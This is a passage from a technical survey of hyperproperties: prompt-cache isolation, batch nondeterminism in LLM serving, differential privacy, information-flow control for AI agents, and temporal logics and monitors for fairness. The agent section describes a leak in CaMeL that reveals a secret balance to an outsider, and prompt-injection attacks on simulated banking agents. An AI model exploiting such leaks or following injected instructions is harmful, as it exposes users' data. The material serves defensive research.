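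Isolation can also fail when two services are combined. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called them directly. But OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, by default sends all its customers' requests under its own credentials, so a provider treats them as coming from one organisation. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cache hits on another customer's prompt in 100% of the tests and OpenAI in 4.8%. Fireworks doesn't report cache hits, but its response times showed that sharing occurred there too. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

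### Other requests in the batch

A server usually runs the model on a *batch* of several users' requests at once. An answer can depend on which other requests are in the batch, even at temperature 0, when the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* drew attention to this in September 2025. In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt on the vLLM server software gave 80 different answers, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum.

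The cause is rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1, so the order of operations matters. GPU programs choose this order partly based on batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GPU computes the sum of four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d) when the batch has one row, because two processors can share the work. With four rows, each processor adds up whole rows from left to right. The difference in the result is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every token after that may change too.

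How often this changes the output depends on the test. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the most likely token for 1.0% of prompts. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), varying only the load on a server running SGLang, another serving program, changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Ben would probably learn little about Ana this way, because the number and length of the other requests matter more than their wording. But the effect makes testing harder. Someone who tests for fairness by sending two almost identical loan applications could attribute a difference in output to the applicant's group when the server's load caused it.

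The usual remedy is to fix one order of operations for all batch sizes. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, this reduced the 80 answers to one but lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. With this remedy, reordering the requests changed no output on 3,380 test items in *Exact on Paper* (2026). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's version. Newer methods are faster. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to the same size, so that the fast GPU programs always use the same order. One step of generation took 32.6 ms with padding, 88.4 ms with the usual remedy and 19.4 ms with neither. Xin and colleagues also keep the fast programs but fix the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch, and report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token.

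Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define what such a server should guarantee. Take any two executions of the server and a request in each, with the same prompt and the same initial random state. As far as both requests have received output, the tokens and the scores behind them must be identical to the last bit. This is non-interference with everything except the user's own prompt and random state as high input, and it is 2-safety. Qin and colleagues tested it on two models. In the batch tests they varied the other requests, and in the cache tests they let an earlier request fill the cache. The table shows how many pairs of scores matched:

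| Server and mode | Batch, Llama 3.1 8B | Batch, Gemma 3 4B | Cache, Llama 3.1 8B | Cache, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177/296 | 70/296 | 3/14 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296/296 | 193/296 | 14/14 | 11/14 |
| SGLang, default | 156/296 | 81/296 | 4/14 | 2/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296/296 | 206/296 | 14/14 | 10/14 |
| Vosti | 296/296 | 296/296 | 14/14 | 14/14 |

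Vendors' reproducible-output modes passed on Llama and failed on Gemma, so a pass on one model is weak evidence of a pass on another. Both vLLM and SGLang used the FlashAttention 3 backend in these tests. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the chosen token.

Qin and colleagues' proof for their own server, Vosti, has two parts. The first shows that the scores at each step depend only on the request's own tokens, even when requests share cached values, provided that each GPU program treats a request the same in every batch. The second shows that the GPU programs meet this condition. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it covers only tokens and scores, not timing. Because Vosti reuses cached values across requests, an attacker who measures response times might still detect another user's prompt, even though the server provably meets the definition.

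### Training data

To cover training data, a run has to start before training. Its input includes every training record, and its output includes the finished model's later responses to Ben. Strict non-interference would require those responses to stay the same if Ana's record were changed.

A provider can achieve that for Ana by leaving out her record, but it can't do so for all contributors at once and still have a model that learns from data. The chain argument for constant classifiers applies again, with training sets in place of inputs. Changing one record at a time can turn any training set into any other of the same size, so if no single change affects the model, every training set of that size produces the same model.

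*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, allows each change a small effect. A randomised training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0 the two distributions must be equal, which is probabilistic non-interference. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. If the model gives Ben a particular answer with probability 1% for one version of Ana's record, that probability is between 0.90% and 1.11% for every other version. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, and the 1% could become 99.97% for another version. A widely used variant adds a small number δ to the right side to permit rare exceptions.

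The small effects add up along the chain, so the factor for k changed records is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 records, it is e¹⁰⁰, which is no restriction in practice. The model can therefore learn what many people have in common. With the same ε, someone who contributes twenty records has a weaker guarantee, with a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. Differential privacy also doesn't stop Ben from inferring things about Ana from what the model learned about other people.

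The other common relaxation lets some data fully affect some users' outputs but not others'. The provider lists the sources that may influence each user's output, and two runs that agree on those sources must give that user the same output. For example, a company could train a shared model only on data that everyone may see, and use a customer's own records only in that customer's prompts. If Ana and Ben are both customers, Ana's records then affect her answers but not Ben's.

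### Agents that handle several people's data

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mailbox or a bank account. It may read Ana's emails and write to Ben in the same task. Anything in its context can influence everything it writes afterwards, and nobody can reliably tell from a message to Ben whether Ana's emails affected it.

*Information-flow control* does not require knowing whether a particular piece of data influenced an output. The program around the model labels each piece of data by its source, gives each result the labels of everything used to produce it, and checks the labels before sending anything. The idea dates from the 1970s, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys its use in agents. In FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a model's response takes the labels of all messages and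 tool descriptions in its input. This is safe but often too cautious, because one confidential email makes the system label everything that follows as confidential, even if the email had no influence.

Labels follow a single run, whereas non-interference compares two, so it is easy to miss a leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found one in CaMeL, a leading system of this kind. Their example is a variant of a classic program, which works roughly like this:

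1. Set the variables "rich" and "tmp" to true.
2. If the secret bank balance is above a threshold, set "tmp" to false.
3. If "tmp" is still true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, email an outsider.

When the balance is high, the program never changes "rich", so CaMeL treats this variable as public and lets the email through. When the balance is low, no email goes out. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is high or low, even though CaMeL applied its labelling rules correctly in both runs.

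Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which they can prove that such leaks don't occur. The program's changeable state is its conversation with the model, and the interpreter halts any run in which adding a message to a public conversation depends on a secret. Their main theorem is that if two starting points look the same to an observer who may see only certain labels, their distributions of visible results are *compatible*. This means that some third distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as each of them does. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because halted and endless runs have no result.

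If every run finishes, compatible distributions are equal, and the theorem amounts to probabilistic non-interference. Otherwise, the secret can affect whether a run finishes. If 10% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 30% with another, the statistical distance between the distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most 20%, the average of the two rates. To construct the third distribution, the proof uses a modified interpreter that skips each computation as soon as its label becomes secret. The modified interpreter's results cannot depend on the secret, and it produces each visible result at least as often as the original interpreter does.

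The LLMbda non-interference theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during the run, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a non-interference theorem for one fixed agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Applying the LLMbda theorem to a real model requires assuming that each response is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. A server whose answers vary with how requests are batched violates this assumption. The theorem also does not cover response times, so it does not rule out a leak through a shared prompt cache.

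Useful agents need exceptions to the labelling rules. LLMbda lets a program *endorse* untrusted data, such as the category of an incoming email, which means treating it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot expose secrets, but it can let an attacker's text influence trusted actions. In tests on simulated banking tasks with three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs with planted malicious instructions. Without attacks, the LLMbda agent completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policy checks on.

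Other proofs cover less. *APPA* (2026) proves that when an agent delegates work to a separate branch, the data read there restricts that branch's label and leaves its parent's unchanged. This result concerns labels within one run. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proves a confidentiality theorem for an agent that handles one person's records. Once the agent reads a record, its whole context counts as secret, but a checker can still release a message it classifies as safe. If the checker is wrong, the message can leak the record even though the labels are correct.

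## Group fairness as a condition on rates over a whole population

*Group fairness* requires a system to treat two groups alike on average. It compares rates, such as the share of each group that gets a loan, and places no condition on any particular pair of applicants. The simplest version, *demographic parity*, requires equal approval rates:

P(a | g) = P(a | ¬g)

Here P(a | g) is the probability that the model approves an applicant drawn at random from the group, and P(a | ¬g) is the same probability for applicants outside it. If the bank approves 30 of 100 applicants from the group and 60 of 100 applicants outside it, the rates are 0.30 and 0.60. The gap is 0.30, so the bank violates parity.

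Exact equality is rare in practice, so most checks allow some tolerance. A check can limit the difference between the two rates, for example to 0.05, or it can limit their ratio. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the ratio, following a legal guideline on hiring known as the "80% rule", which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. The bank fails this test because its ratio is 50%.

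*Equalised odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, compares the groups separately among people who deserve approval and people who don't. Let r be true if the applicant would repay the loan. The requirement is:

P(a | g, r) = P(a | ¬g, r) and P(a | g, ¬r) = P(a | ¬g, ¬r)

Requiring only the first equation gives *equal opportunity*. A bank can check these equations only if it knows who would repay, and it never finds out for the people it refuses.

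The two requirements can conflict. Suppose the 30 group members and 60 outsiders the bank approved are exactly the people who would repay. Equalised odds then holds, because in both groups the bank approves everyone who would repay and no one who would not, but the approval rates still differ by 0.30. If the bank reached parity by approving 30 more group members, it would approve 30 of the 70 who would not repay but none of the 40 outsiders who would not, so equalised odds would fail. When the groups repay at different rates, a bank can satisfy both requirements only by approving people who would repay at the same rate as people who would not.

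### What a set of traces leaves out

Suppose a trace records only an applicant's group and the answer. There are four possible traces: {g}{a}{a}…, {g}∅∅…, ∅{a}{a}… and ∅∅∅…. The bank that approves 30 applicants in one group and 60 in the other produces all four, and so does a bank that approves 60 in each, because both banks approve some people and refuse others in each group. A set contains a trace only once, however many applicants produced it, so the two banks have the same set of traces. Any logic that depends only on this set therefore cannot distinguish the banks, although only the second satisfies parity.

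Parity is a requirement on a model together with a population, so recording more about each applicant does not solve the problem. The income model from the lending example has the same four traces in every population, one for each kind of applicant, but its gap varies. The gap is 0.30 if 30% of the group and 60% of outsiders have high incomes, and 0 in a town where the two shares are equal.

The specification has to include information that a bare set of traces lacks. It could give each applicant an identity, so that 200 applicants have 200 different traces. It could also give each trace a count, or a probability as in probabilistic team semantics.

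### Why no fixed number of runs proves a violation

With identities, parity is again a condition on sets of traces. A finite set satisfies it if the share of approved traces is the same in both groups, or if one group is absent. Every one-trace set passes, since it contains only one group. The set of 200 traces with 30 approvals in one group and 60 in the other fails. By the one-trace test, parity is therefore a hyperproperty and not a trace property.

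*Removing runs from a fair set can make it unfair.* Suppose a set contains one approved and one refused applicant from a group, and one of each from outside it, so that both approval rates are 0.5. Removing the approved group member and the refused outsider changes the rates to 0 for the group and 1 for outsiders. The gap between the rates rises from 0 to 1, so the smaller set is unfair under every tolerance below 1.

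*Adding runs to an unfair set can make it fair.* If we add 100 outsiders whom the bank refuses to the 200 applicants, the outsiders' approval rate falls to 60/200 = 0.30, which equals the group's. Adding 75 approved group members instead also makes the rates equal, because the group's rate rises to 105/175 = 0.60.

Removing runs can violate parity, so parity is not k-safety for any k. Adding runs can also restore parity, which gives a direct proof. Given any finite collection of observed runs, we can add a refused applicant from the same group for every approved one, and an approved applicant for every refused one. Both groups then have an approval rate of exactly one half, so the observations did not rule out a fair system. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement a *liveness* hyperproperty if every finite collection of observations can be extended to satisfy it. The same arguments apply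 to equalised odds if everyone in the examples would repay.

Individual fairness is different, because two similar people with different answers remain a violation however many others apply.

The proof assumes that more applicants can always arrive. If the population is fixed at 100 group members and 100 outsiders, and each person gets exactly one answer, 101 runs are enough to show that the rates differ. For example, 60 approved outsiders show that the outsiders' approval rate is at least 60%, and 41 refused group members show that the group's is at most 59%. Self-composition would then need 101 copies of the model, so it is much easier to run the model on all 200 people and count.

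### HyperPCTL

A condition on rates can be stated with probabilities, without a list of people. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic HyperPCTL expresses properties of Markov chains. Its quantifiers range over states, and P(φ_σ) is the probability that a run from state σ satisfies φ. Formulas can add, subtract, multiply and compare these probabilities.

To express parity, give the chain one start state for each group. From there it moves to a random applicant from that group and then to the answer. The requirement becomes:

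∀σ. ∀σ′. (start_σ ∧ start_σ′) → P(F a_σ) = P(F a_σ′)

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use a formula of this form as an example, though not for fairness. In their chain, both start states reach a with probability 0.44, so the formula holds. In the lending example, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.60, so it fails. With a tolerance of 0.05, the equation becomes P(F a_σ) − P(F a_σ′) ≤ 0.05. The formula can express equalised odds if there are four start states, one for each combination of group and repayment, and r_σ ↔ r_σ′ is added to the left of the arrow.

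The choice of start states changes what the formula requires. If every applicant had a separate start state, the formula would require all applicants to have an equal chance of a loan.

Model checking HyperPCTL is decidable. For a formula with n quantifiers, the algorithm computes the probabilities on the n-fold self-composition of the chain. For a fixed formula, such as the one for parity, it runs in polynomial time in the size of the chain. When the number of quantifiers is not fixed, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and this algorithm needs exponential space.

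The logic can also express differential privacy. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's example is a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second flip decides between "yes" and "no". Someone who has done the activity answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so the survey is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3.

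### Disintegration Temporal Logic

Each group needed its own start state because HyperPCTL has no conditional probabilities. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026) add them to the logic in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*. Their operator P(φ | [A], B) is the probability of φ given the values of the atoms in A at all earlier steps and the values of the atoms in B at every step, including future ones. A complete infinite trace usually has probability zero, so the textbook formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Disintegration is the mathematical technique that defines conditional probabilities in such cases.

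Carelli and Finkbeiner give no fairness example, but exact parity fits their logic:

P(X (P(a | [g]) = P(a))) = 1

The operator X moves to step 1, when the applicant's group is already known. The inner equation compares the approval rate for that group with the overall rate, and the outer condition requires the equation to hold with probability 1, so it must hold for both groups. With equal numbers of applicants from each, the overall rate in the lending example is 0.45, which matches neither 0.30 nor 0.60. Equalised odds needs only one more atom:

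P(X (P(a | [g, r]) = P(a | [r]))) = 1

No algorithm can check every formula of the full logic. Carelli and Finkbeiner prove this by reduction from the undecidable problem of whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some input with probability above one half. But both fairness formulas belong to the *linear fragment*, where conditional probabilities can be compared only for equality. Checking a formula in this fragment takes time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula.

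Unfortunately, a single extra approval is enough to break an exact equation, and the linear fragment has no room for a tolerance. If the share of each group is known, we can avoid conditional probabilities. When half of all applicants belong to the group, the outsiders' lead is at most 0.05 if

2 · P(¬g ∧ X a) − 2 · P(g ∧ X a) ≤ 0.05

and a mirror-image formula limits the group's lead. In the example, the left side is 2 · 0.30 − 2 · 0.15 = 0.30. An ordinary probabilistic model checker can compute both probabilities, so this version does not need the new logic at all.

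Disintegration Temporal Logic is more useful when the history matters. For instance, it can express a stronger form of probabilistic non-interference:

P(G (P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]))) = 1

Here h and l are the high (secret) and low (public) inputs, and o is the low output. At every step, the secret history must add nothing to what the public history reveals about the next output. HyperPCTL can only express that the secret in the initial state has no effect, so it misses secrets that arrive later.

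The logic can also detect failures that don't show up in an average. In one of Carelli and Finkbeiner's examples, a system fails with an overall probability of only 0.05, but in some environments the probability is above 0.4. The formula P(P(bad | env) > 0.4) > 0.1 is true if the probability of failure is above 0.4 for more than a tenth of the environment's runs. With the threshold 0.4, this formula lies outside both fragments that they prove decidable. The second of these, the *qualitative fragment*, can compare inner probabilities only with 0 and 1, and the complexity of checking it is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of the formula. They report no experiments with either fragment.

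### Estimating the rates from samples

These algorithms need a complete Markov chain, which hardly anyone has for a trained model and its applicants. FairSquare, a tool from 2017, instead took a classifier's program and a *population model*, a small random program that generates applicants, and calculated the approval rates by numerical integration. According to Bastani and colleagues, FairSquare handled only neural networks with a single hidden layer of three units.

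Bastani and colleagues' tool, VeriFair, draws random applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on them and stops when it has enough data for a verdict. It does not need access to the classifier's internals. VeriFair took 697 seconds on a network with about 16 million parameters that recognises hand-drawn sketches, whereas the largest network in FairSquare's tests had 37 parameters. VeriFair's verdict can be wrong, but the user chooses the probability of an error, which was 10⁻¹⁰ in the sketch test. The tool may run forever if the ratio of the rates is exactly at the threshold, because no finite sample can then establish whether the ratio meets it.

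Their introductory example shows how much depends on the population. A program offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. Gender is not an input, so the program satisfies dependency fairness. In the population model, years of experience are normally distributed with a mean of 15 for men and 10 for women, and a standard deviation of 5 for both. College rank has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. The offer rates work out to 97.8% for men and 84.5% for women. Their ratio of 0.86 passes the 80% rule, but the gap of 0.13 would fail a tolerance of 0.05. An error in the population model would change both the ratio and the gap, and VeriFair's tiny error probability does not account for such errors.

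Sampling was already a popular way to check temporal formulas about single runs of a probabilistic system. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, developed sampling algorithms for a new logic that compares several runs. This logic, HyperPCTL\*, quantifies over random paths instead of states and can apply arithmetic to the resulting probabilities, including division. Parity with a tolerance therefore needs no special start states:

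P^π(g^π ∧ X a^π) / P^π(g^π) − P^ρ(¬g^ρ ∧ X a^ρ) / P^ρ(¬g^ρ) ≥ −0.05

Together with the reverse inequality, this limits the gap. The method collects random paths until the evidence clearly favours "true" or "false", and keeps the rates of both kinds of error below limits the user sets. The true value must lie outside an *indifference region* around the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a timing leak in encryption, an anonymity protocol, parallel programs and a cache, and it gave the correct answer in all four cases.

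### Quantitative Hyper-Logic

Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, go further and return a number instead of a verdict. In their Quantitative Hyper-Logic, or QHL, the quantifiers MAX, MIN and E take the largest, smallest and average value over the runs. A condition after the sign ∼ restricts which runs count. They mention fairness only in passing, but the parity gap is easy to write:

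| E π_∼g. a(π) − E π′_∼¬g. a(π′) |

The function a(π) is 1 if the model approves the applicant in run π and 0 if it refuses. The formula's value in the lending example is 0.30. Equalised odds needs two such formulas, one for people who would repay and one for people who would not.

The tool, SVHyper, guarantees that its estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an average of zeros and ones, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples:

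N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The parity formula contains two averages, so each gets half of ε, and the algorithm's rules give each a quarter of δ. With ε and δ both set to 0.05 overall, the check requires sampling 4,061 applicants from each group, or 8,122 in total. Ahmadian and Torfah report the same total for a formula of this shape, which compares how often a multithreaded program gives a certain output under two different secrets. Reducing ε to 0.01 raised the total to 203,008 samples, but the check still took only about 2.5 seconds.

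SVHyper draws runs at random and discards those that don't meet the condition. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, finding 4,061 of them takes about 406,000 draws. Hoeffding's inequality also gives wide margins. If our 200 applicants were only a sample, the margin would be about 0.32, so a gap of 0.30 would not show that the underlying rates differ. The same gap would be highly significant under a standard test for comparing two proportions.

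For MAX and MIN, the tool fits a curve to the most extreme values in the sample and extrapolates to the limit. It cannot know the number of samples in advance, and the guarantee depends on how well the curve fits. Some results from the case studies were:

| Case | Value estimated | Samples | Time | ε | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, dictionary size 10⁴ | Success rate of the best single guess | 17,059,000 | 142 s | 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
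| Passwords, dictionary size 10¹² | Success rate of the best single guess | 37,113,700 | 322 s | 0.02 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Chip with a 16-bit register | Largest average difference in power use, in millivolts | 340,993,500 | 1,364 s | 4 | 21.23 | 22.0 |
| Anonymity network, 15 messages per batch | Smallest number of possible senders | 20,867,900 | 55 s | 1.5 | 3.97 | 4.0 |

All the estimates are within the tolerance, but they require a lot of computation because each outer sample needs its own set of inner samples. A parity check has no nesting and requires far less computation.

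Sampling can miss rare violations. In a test on a hardware bus controller, an exact model checker found two runs that violated a non-interference requirement, but SVHyper took 90,000 samples and reported that the requirement held. With ε = 0.05, SVHyper may miss violations that occur less than 5% of the time. This is a serious weakness for individual fairness, which a single pair of applicants can violate. It matters much less for parity, because cases that make up less than 5% of a group change that group's approval rate by less than 0.05.

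The tolerance ε also affects how to read a result near the threshold. In a test for a timing leak, Ahmadian and Torfah estimated a difference of 0.011 with ε = 0.01 and counted it as a violation because it was above 0.01, but the true difference could have been as small as 0.001. With the same ε, a regulator needs an estimate above 0.06 to prove that a gap exceeds 0.05.

### Monitoring decisions as they happen

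A regulator may have neither the model nor a population model, only the bank's decisions as they come in. Henzinger, Karimi, Kueffner and Mallik presented monitors for this situation at the 2023 conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV). After each decision, the monitor updates an interval that contains, with a given probability, the true value of a measure such as the parity gap. The interval narrows as the monitor sees more decisions.

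The monitor observes one long run in which the applicants follow one another. It can assess parity, a hyperproperty, from this single run because it assumes that the bank and its applicants behave like a Markov chain with fixed but unknown probabilities. Under this assumption, a long history is a good sample of what the system does in general. LTL still could not describe the requirement on this run, because the finite automata behind ordinary temporal monitors cannot check statistical properties (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring of Static Fairness*).

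Their 2025 version distinguishes two guarantees. A *pointwise* monitor with 95% confidence has at least a 95% probability of being right at any given moment. If a regulator checks it after every decision and acts on the first alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. Such a regulator needs a *uniform* monitor, which has at least a 95% probability of being right at all moments at once. Its intervals are wider, so it takes longer to detect a real gap. In experiments with lending and college admissions, both kinds took less than a millisecond per update.

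*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extends the method to systems whose internal state is partly hidden, for example when the monitor sees an applicant's group but not the credit score. This requires stronger assumptions. The system must already have settled into its long-run behaviour, and there must be a known upper limit on how long its past states noticeably affect that behaviour.

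If the bank retrains its model, the probabilities change and the old decisions no longer describe the new system. Henzinger and colleagues developed separate monitors for populations that change in response to decisions, but these give only the pointwise guarantee. They also built tools that alter a decision when necessary to keep the system fair. Unlike the monitors, these tools require the precise probabilities of the system's inputs and outputs.

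## How team semantics evaluates a temporal formula on a set of runs

Team semantics comes from a branch of logic that studies what one choice may depend on. Take the statement "for every x there is a y, chosen without knowledge of x, such that…". Logicians often picture it as a game in which one player picks x and the other picks y. If the second player cannot see x, she needs one y that works for every value x might have. She therefore needs to know which *sets* of values allow the same winning reply, not just which single values allow one. In 1997, Wilfrid Hodges built this idea into a semantics in which sets of assignments, rather than single assignments, satisfy a formula. Hodges recalls in *Logics of imperfect information* that he almost convinced himself he would need sets of sets, sets of sets of sets, and so on, but sets of assignments were enough.

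Väänänen's *Dependence Logic* (2007) adopted Hodges's sets, now called teams, and added atoms for "x determines y". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dependence Logic* (2017), a job candidate's score alone determines the offer if any two candidates with the same score get the same offer. The bank's "income alone decides approval" has the same form. Krebs, Meier and Virtema's *A Team Based Variant of CTL* (2015) introduced teams to temporal logic, and *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties* (2017), by Krebs, Meier and colleagues, extended the approach to LTL.

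### The clauses

TeamLTL has the same formulas as LTL, except that "not" may appear only directly in front of an atomic statement. Moving each "not" inwards puts an LTL formula into this form, so ¬X φ becomes X ¬φ, and ¬(φ U ψ) becomes ¬φ R ¬ψ, where R is the "release" operator. The formula h → X a becomes ¬h ∨ X a.

Let T[k] be the team that remains after deleting the first k steps of every trace in T. Krebs and colleagues give these clauses for the synchronous version, in which time advances on all traces together:

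| Formula | True of the team T if |
|---|---|
| p | every trace in T lists p at step 0 |
| ¬p | no trace in T lists p at step 0 |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true of T |
| φ ∨ ψ | T is the union of two teams, with φ true of one and ψ true of the other |
| X φ | φ is true of T[1] |
| φ U ψ | for some k, ψ is true of T[k] and φ is true of T[j] for every j < k |
| φ R ψ | for every k, ψ is true of T[k] or φ is true of T[j] for some j < k |

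F φ then means that φ is true of T[k] for some k, and G φ means that φ is true of T[k] for every k.

The biased lending model is the team {g,h}∅∅…, {g}∅∅…, {h}{a}{a}… and ∅∅∅…. The formula h is false of this team because two traces lack h, and ¬h is false because the other two have it. X a and X ¬a are also both false, because a holds at step 1 in one trace but not in the other three. To evaluate them, we delete step 0 from every trace. This leaves only {a}{a}… and ∅∅…, because the three refusals are now identical and a set contains each trace only once. A formula after X can therefore no longer refer to the applicant.

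The two high earners in the income model, {g,h}{a}{a}… and {h}{a}{a}…, form a team that illustrates "until". The formula h U a is true of this team with k = 1. It is false of the whole income model because the low earners never get a loan.

A team can violate a release formula that each of its traces satisfies. In ordinary LTL, h R ¬a means that no approval comes unless an earlier step showed a high income, and every trace of the biased model satisfies it. The team does not satisfy it, because the team clause for R requires one earlier step at which every trace has h. Someone has a loan at k = 1, so ¬a is false of T[1], but h is false of T[0] because not everyone has a high income.

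### Splitting the team

The clause for ∨, the *splitjunction*, is the least familiar. A team satisfies it if we can split the team into two parts, with the left side true of one part and the right side true of the other. In the income model, ¬h ∨ X a, "every high earner gets the loan", is true because we can put the two low earners in one part, where ¬h is true, and the two high earners in the other, where X a is true. The formula fails in the biased model because ¬h is true only of the low earners, so the refused high earner has to go in the other part, where X a fails. Ordinary LTL gives the same verdicts. If "or" instead required one side to be true of the whole team, the formula would also fail for the income model, which contains both high earners and people without loans.

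The two parts may overlap, and either may be empty. A team of four traces can be split in 16 ways if the parts must be disjoint and in 81 ways if they may overlap. For plain TeamLTL, checking the 16 disjoint splits is enough.

Because each side of a splitjunction gets its own part of the team, it also gets its own choice of time. Krebs and colleagues' 2017 example has two traces:

{p}∅∅∅… and ∅{p}∅∅…

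F p is false of this team, because p is true of the first trace only at step 0 and of the second only at step 1. But F p ∨ F p is true, because we can put each trace in its own part and choose k = 0 for one and k = 1 for the other. φ ∨ φ is therefore weaker than φ, and a tool that simplifies φ ∨ φ to φ changes the specification. In general, F p ∨ F p is true if there are two steps such that every trace has p at one of them, and each further copy of F p allows one more step. In the release example, (h R ¬a) ∨ (h R ¬a) is likewise true of the biased model, because we can split the model's traces by income.

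The position of the splitjunction matters for the same reason. F (p ∨ q) requires a single step at which every trace has p or q, while F p ∨ F q allows one step for the p-part and another for the q-part. G (φ ∨ ψ) allows a new split at every step, while G φ ∨ G ψ requires the same split to work at every step.

### One deadline for all runs

Let p now mean that a run has ended. A finished run repeats its last step, so p stays true once it becomes true. F p then expresses *bounded termination*, which means that there is a number n such that every run has ended by step n. To contrast this with ordinary termination, Krebs and colleagues use a team that contains, for every n, a run tₙ that ends after exactly n steps. Every run in this team ends, but there is no step by which all of them have ended, so F p is false.

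No finite set of observed runs can refute bounded termination, because any finite set of terminating runs has a latest end time. Adding a second copy of F p makes no difference here, because the later of the two deadlines covers both parts.

Consider a language model that can either add a token or stop at each step. Its runs include answers of every finite length and one that never ends, so both kinds of termination fail. If we discard the endless run as unrealistic, every remaining run ends, but F p is still false because there is no single step by which all of them have ended. If answers are limited to 4,096 tokens, F p is true.

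The two kinds of termination coincide for the set of all traces of a finite Kripke structure. Suppose the first n states on a path through an n-state structure do not satisfy p. If the path has visited some state twice, another path can repeat that loop forever without reaching p. Otherwise, it has visited every state, and p holds in none of them. In both cases some run never reaches p, so if every run terminates, every run does so within n steps. The distinction matters only for other teams, such as those from an infinite-state system or from a structure with some of its paths removed.

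If p can become false again, F p means only that there is a step at which all traces have p simultaneously. F G p expresses a lasting condition. *Linear-time Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (Virtema, Hofmann and colleagues, 2020) uses F G ¬a to mean that, from some common step on, event a never happens again on any trace.

### Structural properties

Team logics differ in how the truth of a formula on one team constrains its truth on other teams. Krebs and colleagues check five such properties for TeamLTL. Three of them hold:

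- *Empty team property.* Every formula is true of the team with no traces. This includes p ∧ ¬p, written ⊥, which is true of no other team. A system always has at least one trace, so the property matters mainly for empty parts of a split.
- *Downward closure.* A formula that is true of a team is true of all its subteams. TeamLTL therefore cannot express "somebody gets a loan", which is true of the income model but not of its two low earners.
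- *Agreement with LTL on single traces.* A formula is true of {t} exactly when t satisfies it as an ordinary LTL formula.

The other two properties fail for F p, which is true of each trace in the two-trace example but false of both together. *Union closure* would require a formula true of two teams to be true of their union. *Flatness*, the one-trace test applied to a formula, would require a formula to be true of a team exactly when it is true of each trace separately.

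A TeamLTL formula is flat exactly when it expresses a trace property, and an LTL checker can test a flat formula one trace at a time. The clauses imply that atoms are flat and that ∧, ∨, X and G preserve flatness. Only U, R and F (a special case of U) can break it. This is why the verdicts for ¬h ∨ X a were the same as in LTL and those for h R ¬a were not.

Krebs and colleagues note that a formula is flat exactly when it is both downward closed and union closed. For infinite teams, this holds only if union closure covers unions of arbitrarily many teams. F G p is downward closed, and it is closed under unions of two teams because we can take the later of the two steps from which p always holds. But it is not flat, because it is true of each trace tₙ above on its own and false of the team containing all of them.

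*k-coherence* is a weaker property than flatness. A formula is k-coherent if it is true of a team exactly when it is true of every subteam of at most k traces, so flatness is the same as 1-coherence. F p is not k-coherent for any k, since it is true of every finite subteam of the traces tₙ but false of the whole team.

### Dependence, inclusion and generalised atoms

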